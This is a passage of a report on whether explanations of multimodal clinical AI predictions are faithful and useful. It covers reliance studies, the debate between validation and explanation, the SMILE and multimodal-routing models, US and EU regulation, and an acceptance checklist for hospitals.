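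Explanations that include evidence against the model's answer may do better. Ud Din and colleagues' review includes two studies with positive safety results. One showed 10 clinicians the evidence for and against a diagnosis. The other gave 16 readers similar past cases to compare for themselves, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. The samples are too small to settle the question, but showing contrary evidence suits the invented patient, whose normal temperature counts against pneumonia.

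Doctors could also act on seeing how far the prediction falls when their own note is left out. None of the recent experiments gave clinicians this information, so its effect on their decisions is unknown.

### When to show the advice

Zewe reports that the MIT researchers suggest users commit to a diagnosis before the software offers its own. Jackson and colleagues, however, include a study in which clinicians performed better when they saw the advice first. Xu and colleagues tested both orders and found no difference in final accuracy, but seeing the advice first increased the share of "deferential" physicians, by 19 percentage points among those who got written explanations.

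These findings may be consistent, because seeing the advice first probably makes people follow it more, which helps if the model is better than they are and hurts if it isn't. Jackson and colleagues found that experts were generally less willing to accept advice than less experienced clinicians, and two studies found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. Advice therefore changes experts' performance less, whether the model is good or bad.

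Almost all of this evidence comes from surveys and simulations. Ud Din and colleagues describe a deployment in which 45 emergency physicians received predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps for COVID-19 chest films during routine work. The model was accurate, but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses. Only 2 of Jackson and colleagues' 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and only one followed clinicians over time, for two weeks. None of the 45 gave clinicians feedback on whether the advice had been right, which is how doctors normally learn when to trust a colleague.

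## Deciding whether an explanation is good enough for clinical use

*Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (2022) proposes setting minimum standards for explanations according to the need and the risk in each clinical situation. Developers, hospitals and individual doctors use explanations for different purposes, so they need different standards.

Developers use explanations to look for faults. A false lead wastes some of their time, but they can test each lead directly, so an explanation method is useful to them if it occasionally points to a real fault. The heatmaps that highlighted pacemakers and chest tubes were good enough for this.

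A hospital auditing a model before buying it wants to know how the model behaves across many of its own patients, and random errors in single explanations partly cancel over that many cases. Suppose the prediction comes mainly from the note for 60 of 100 patients and from the film for the other 40, and the explanation method names the wrong source for a random tenth of patients. The audit would then count about 58 patients whose prediction came mainly from the note. Errors that always favored the film would not cancel, so the hospital still has to test the method.

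A doctor using the same method to decide about one patient can't average its errors over many patients. It has a 10% chance of giving a wrong explanation for the invented patient, and her doctor can't tell whether it has.

### Validation instead of explanation

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote examines three responses to models that nobody can interpret: explaining them afterward, relying on evidence that they are reliable, and building interpretable models instead.

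Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made the best-known case for relying on evidence in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They accept that explanations can help people study a model in general, but they don't think explanations can justify a decision about one patient. Their argument has two main premises:

1. Doctors often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for the patient in front of them, so they fall back on intuition.
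2. Doctors need assurance that the model works, and thorough validation, inside and outside the hospital that developed it, provides this more directly.

*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) replies that the first premise applies mostly to images. A single pixel means nothing, so a bright patch over a kidney doesn't show that the model detected a kidney. A glucose value has a clear meaning, and a clinician can judge whether using it was sensible. The invented patient's doctor can judge "known heart failure" and a temperature of 36.8 °C this way, but not a bright patch over the haze. She also doesn't have to guess what the model detected to understand that its prediction falls from 77% to 43% without her note.

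On the second premise, Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations can't replace validation, but they see no need to choose between the two. Validation also doesn't show whether the doctor is counting her own note twice. Suppose that in validation, 77 of every 100 patients with this score had edema. The doctor started at 50%, and knowing about the patient's heart failure raised her estimate to 77%. If she then treats the model as a second, independent source, she will end up at about 92%, but she should have stayed at 77% if the model relied only on her note.

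Supporters of validation also point out that doctors prescribe drugs that work for unknown reasons. Cinà and colleagues answer that medicine requires more understanding for some tools than for others. For example, only trained specialists may operate radiography machines. They also note that AI can become unreliable when its input data change, which is less of a concern with drugs.

### Models that are interpretable by design

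Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build models people can follow instead of explaining models they can't, mainly on grounds of faithfulness, accuracy and human error.

She argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If explanations are right 90% of the time, the user can't trust any particular one. An explanation may also match the model's predictions while using different features. For example, a surrogate model could attribute a prediction of rearrest to a person's race when the original model used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

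This objection is strong against surrogates but weaker against direct measurements. "The score falls from 1.2 to −0.3 when the placeholder replaces the note" is a true but incomplete description of the model, and a doctor may infer more from it than it shows.

Rudin's second premise is that interpretable models need not be less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' accuracy differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results led to improvements in the data, which helped much more. Her evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful measurements. She acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains for images, but thinks developers can make those models somewhat interpretable without losing accuracy. DDxBasis, the chest-film classifier with built-in comparisons between diagnoses, lost a little accuracy.

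Her third premise is that a black box with an explanation attached makes decisions more complicated and mistakes more likely. COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting rearrest, uses more than 130 inputs. If 1% of entries had a typing error, more than half of the forms would contain at least one. The reply is that people make mistakes with transparent models too. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* summarizes a 2020 talk in which Ghassemi cited an experiment where people caught fewer of a model's obvious errors when they could see its formula than when it was a black box.

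### Reasons as grounds for disagreeing

Cinà and colleagues argue that clinicians should be able to weigh a model's output against their other findings, as they do when a scan suggests infection but the blood tests don't. If an explanation shows that a lab result lowered the predicted risk, and the clinician finds that result worrying, the clinician has grounds to reject the prediction. The argument assumes that doctors must be free to disagree with the software, which few people dispute, and that they need an explanation of its output to disagree well.

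The second assumption is doubtful. A doctor can reject a prediction of edema by pointing to a fever and a normal heart, without knowing how the model arrived at it. Explanations help a doctor catch errors only if they tend to look worse when the prediction is wrong, and the reliance experiments gave little evidence of that. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* summarizes an argument by Babic and colleagues that explanations give users "ersatz understanding", meaning they feel they understand the model better when they don't.

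The case for explaining predictions is strongest when an input is wrong. If someone had typed "known heart failure" into the wrong patient's record, an explanation naming that phrase would let the doctor spot the mistake at once, whereas the model's average accuracy on past patients would not reveal it.

### SMILE

Two multimodal models from 2026 try to make their reasoning visible by design. Yang, Schmatz and colleagues (2026), in *SMILE*, use a small selection network for each modality to score its units, such as scan patches or clinical fields. The model keeps a fixed number of them, sets the rest to zero and predicts from what is left. Training looks for the selection that minimizes

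−I(Y; Z) + β Σ_m I(kept units of m; all units of m)

Here I measures shared information, Y is the diagnosis and Z is the combined representation of the kept units. The first term rewards accurate predictions and the second penalizes keeping more information than needed. To predict how severe a COVID-19 case will become, SMILE keeps 20 of 81 clinical fields and 30 scan patches, although the paper's appendix gives 60 patches.

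The fairest test of whether selecting inputs lowers accuracy compared the same pretrained networks with and without SMILE on 100 people, half of them with glaucoma. With SMILE, agreement with the correct grade, measured by kappa, rose from 65.4% to 69.2% for one network and from 70.1% to 72.4% for the other. On the COVID-19 task, SMILE's accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 83.3% for the best earlier model, but those models differ in many ways besides input selection. SMILE's AUROC was below the best competitor's on two datasets, by 1.3 points for Alzheimer's disease and 8.7 points for depression. So there is no clear sign of a large loss of accuracy, but outside the glaucoma data the paper doesn't report the same network's accuracy with all its inputs visible.

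SMILE's explanations still need testing. The classifier receives only the selected patches, but the selection network also receives the others and could encode a prediction in its selection. If it selected patches at the top of the scan for severe cases and at the bottom for mild ones, the classifier could predict severity from the patches' position.

When Yang and colleagues kept only the highlighted regions of the COVID-19 scans, the predicted probability dropped by 30.2 points for SMILE, 36.4 for LIME and 48.1 for SHAP. LIME and SHAP were at a disadvantage because they explained a different model, one without SMILE's training on partial inputs. SMILE's drop is also oddly large. Its classifier uses only the selected regions, so keeping only those should change the prediction very little, and the paper doesn't explain the drop.

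Yang and colleagues report no check by clinicians. They compared the selected genes with published research, which is a loose test. Two of the studies they cite to link these genes to breast cancer are about colorectal cancer and head and neck cancer.

### Multimodal routing

Hooman, Larson and Wu (2026), in *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction*, divide a model into ten routes. Three use a single modality: measurements, notes or chest films. Six combine an ordered pair, so that "film in light of the note" and "note in light of the film" are separate routes, and one combines all three. For each patient and diagnosis, the model computes

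d = Σ_r R_r α_r e_r

where e_r is the route's content, α_r is how strongly the route is active for this patient and R_r is its relevance to this diagnosis. The explanation lists R_r × α_r for each route.

The routes didn't reduce accuracy compared with other ways of combining the same encoders. The AUROC for predicting death in intensive care was 0.80, against 0.77 for the next best method, and the average over 25 diagnoses was 0.78, against 0.75.

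Hooman and colleagues also removed all the routes that used one modality, without retraining the model, and measured F1. This score combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that were right.

| Diagnosis | All data | Without films | Without notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart failure | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Pneumonia | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Stroke and similar conditions | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

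The researchers take the last row as a sign that the model used a shortcut in the notes. But a chest film can't show a stroke, and the notes came from the whole hospital stay, so a simpler possibility is that they stated the diagnosis. The researchers left out discharge summaries for this reason, but other notes, including radiology reports, could also contain the diagnosis.

This row also shows why route weights are a poor guide to which inputs the model depends on. For these conditions, 40% of the weight was on a route that combines the film with the notes, yet removing the film hardly mattered. A weight doesn't reflect the size or direction of the route's content, and a combined route can carry information from just one of its modalities. Removing a modality is more informative, though the model's training never included missing routes. With measurements alone, its AUROC for death was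 0.76, and adding the film lowered it to 0.70.

As with SMILE, the paper reports no check by clinicians. The researchers interpreted the weights themselves and illustrated them with three patients.

### What the law requires

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's guidance on the exemption is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), whose current version was issued on January 29. To qualify, software must meet four conditions. The first excludes software intended to analyze medical images, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The invented patient's model analyzes a chest film, so it is a device no matter how good its explanation is.

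A version that used only the note and vital signs might qualify if it met the other conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software, according to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*. The National Law Review lists what the FDA recommends providing for this purpose:

- the intended use, users and patients
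- the required inputs
- a plain-language account of how developers built and validated the algorithm
- relevant facts about the patient, including what is unknown

The list doesn't include a test of whether the stated basis reflects what the model computed. The FDA also holds that clinicians may be unable to review the basis when a decision is time-critical. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA hasn't defined "time-critical", so it isn't clear whether the term covers a choice between diuretics and antibiotics in an emergency department.

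A separate US rule requires developers who supply predictive tools as part of certified health IT, such as electronic record systems, to provide "source attributes", often called a model card (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026). Model cards give general information about the model and don't explain individual predictions. The government has proposed to "fully remove" the model card requirements, and Holland & Knight (2026) expects the change to apply as soon as a final rule is published. Hospitals should check whether the final rule has been published before relying on getting a model card.

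The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can interpret and override its output and stay alert to over-reliance. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions, but it doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices.

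These high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them until December 2, 2027, or until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

None of these three sets of rules specifically requires developers to show that an explanation is faithful. Cinà and colleagues doubt that the field is mature enough for hard requirements about explanation methods, and suggest requiring developers to justify their choice of method instead.

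### Do better explanations lead to more use?

Clinicians often say they want explanations. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of cardiovascular professionals' views, describes the lack of explanations as one of the main barriers to adopting AI. But people's answers in interviews and surveys can differ from their behavior. In research that Ghassemi presented in her 2020 talk, experts rated advice as less reliable when they believed it came from AI, but the advice influenced their decisions just as much.

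There is much less evidence about actual use. According to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, some clinical practices were already using heatmaps for quality assurance when researchers showed that the maps located disease less well than radiologists did. Poor quality hadn't stopped those practices from adopting them. In the deployment with 45 emergency physicians, everyone received the same kind of heatmap, so we can't tell from it whether a better one would have changed anything.

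I know of no study that varied the quality of explanations and then measured how much clinicians used the software in routine care. A hospital could run one by giving two groups of wards the same predictions, with a tested explanation in one group and an untested one in the other. The hospital could then count how often doctors opened the explanation and how often they overrode wrong predictions. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (Stan, Stiglic and Juarez, 2026) recommends measuring time and workload as well, since a good explanation that takes five minutes to read may go unused in an emergency department.

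### An acceptance checklist

The checks below use the tests from earlier sections. The hospital should set its thresholds before it sees the results. The second check follows Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, who argue that multimodal systems must add something to the best single test.

| Check | Accept if | Needed for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | Deleting everything recorded after the decision leaves the score unchanged | All three uses |
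| Value of combining data | The model beats its best single modality on the hospital's own past patients, with diagnoses from case review | Audit, single patient |
| Use of each modality | Swapping in a film from a patient with the other diagnosis changes clearly more answers than swapping in one with the same diagnosis; the same for notes | Audit, single patient |
| Faithfulness | Hiding the top-ranked evidence lowers the score much more than hiding random evidence of the same size | All three uses |
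| Dependence on the model | Explanations from a copy with random weights look unrelated to the real ones | All three uses, for heatmaps and attention maps |
| Stability | Repeated runs give the same leading evidence with the same sign | Single patient |
| Missing tests | The explanation lists credit for unmeasured data separately | Audit, single patient |
| Clinicians' evidence | Clinicians have reviewed the mismatches, including cases where the model was wrong | Audit, single patient |
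| Effect on decisions | Doctors resist wrong advice at least as often as they do with the prediction alone | Single patient |

A check with too little data doesn't count as passed. This matters most for the last check, because so few decisions qualify for it. The hospital should also repeat the checks when the vendor updates the model.

If the model passes the first three checks but its explanation fails the others, the hospital can still use the predictions without showing the explanation. No explanation can make up for a failed timing check.

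For the invented patient, the hospital could consider showing her doctor three numbers that come straight from the model: 77% for edema with all the data, 67% without the film and 43% without the note. A superpixel heatmap of her film is harder to justify because a deletion test of it is less reliable, though developers could still use it to look for faults. The three numbers haven't passed the last check either, so the hospital should first test them with doctors on past cases, including some that the model got wrong.
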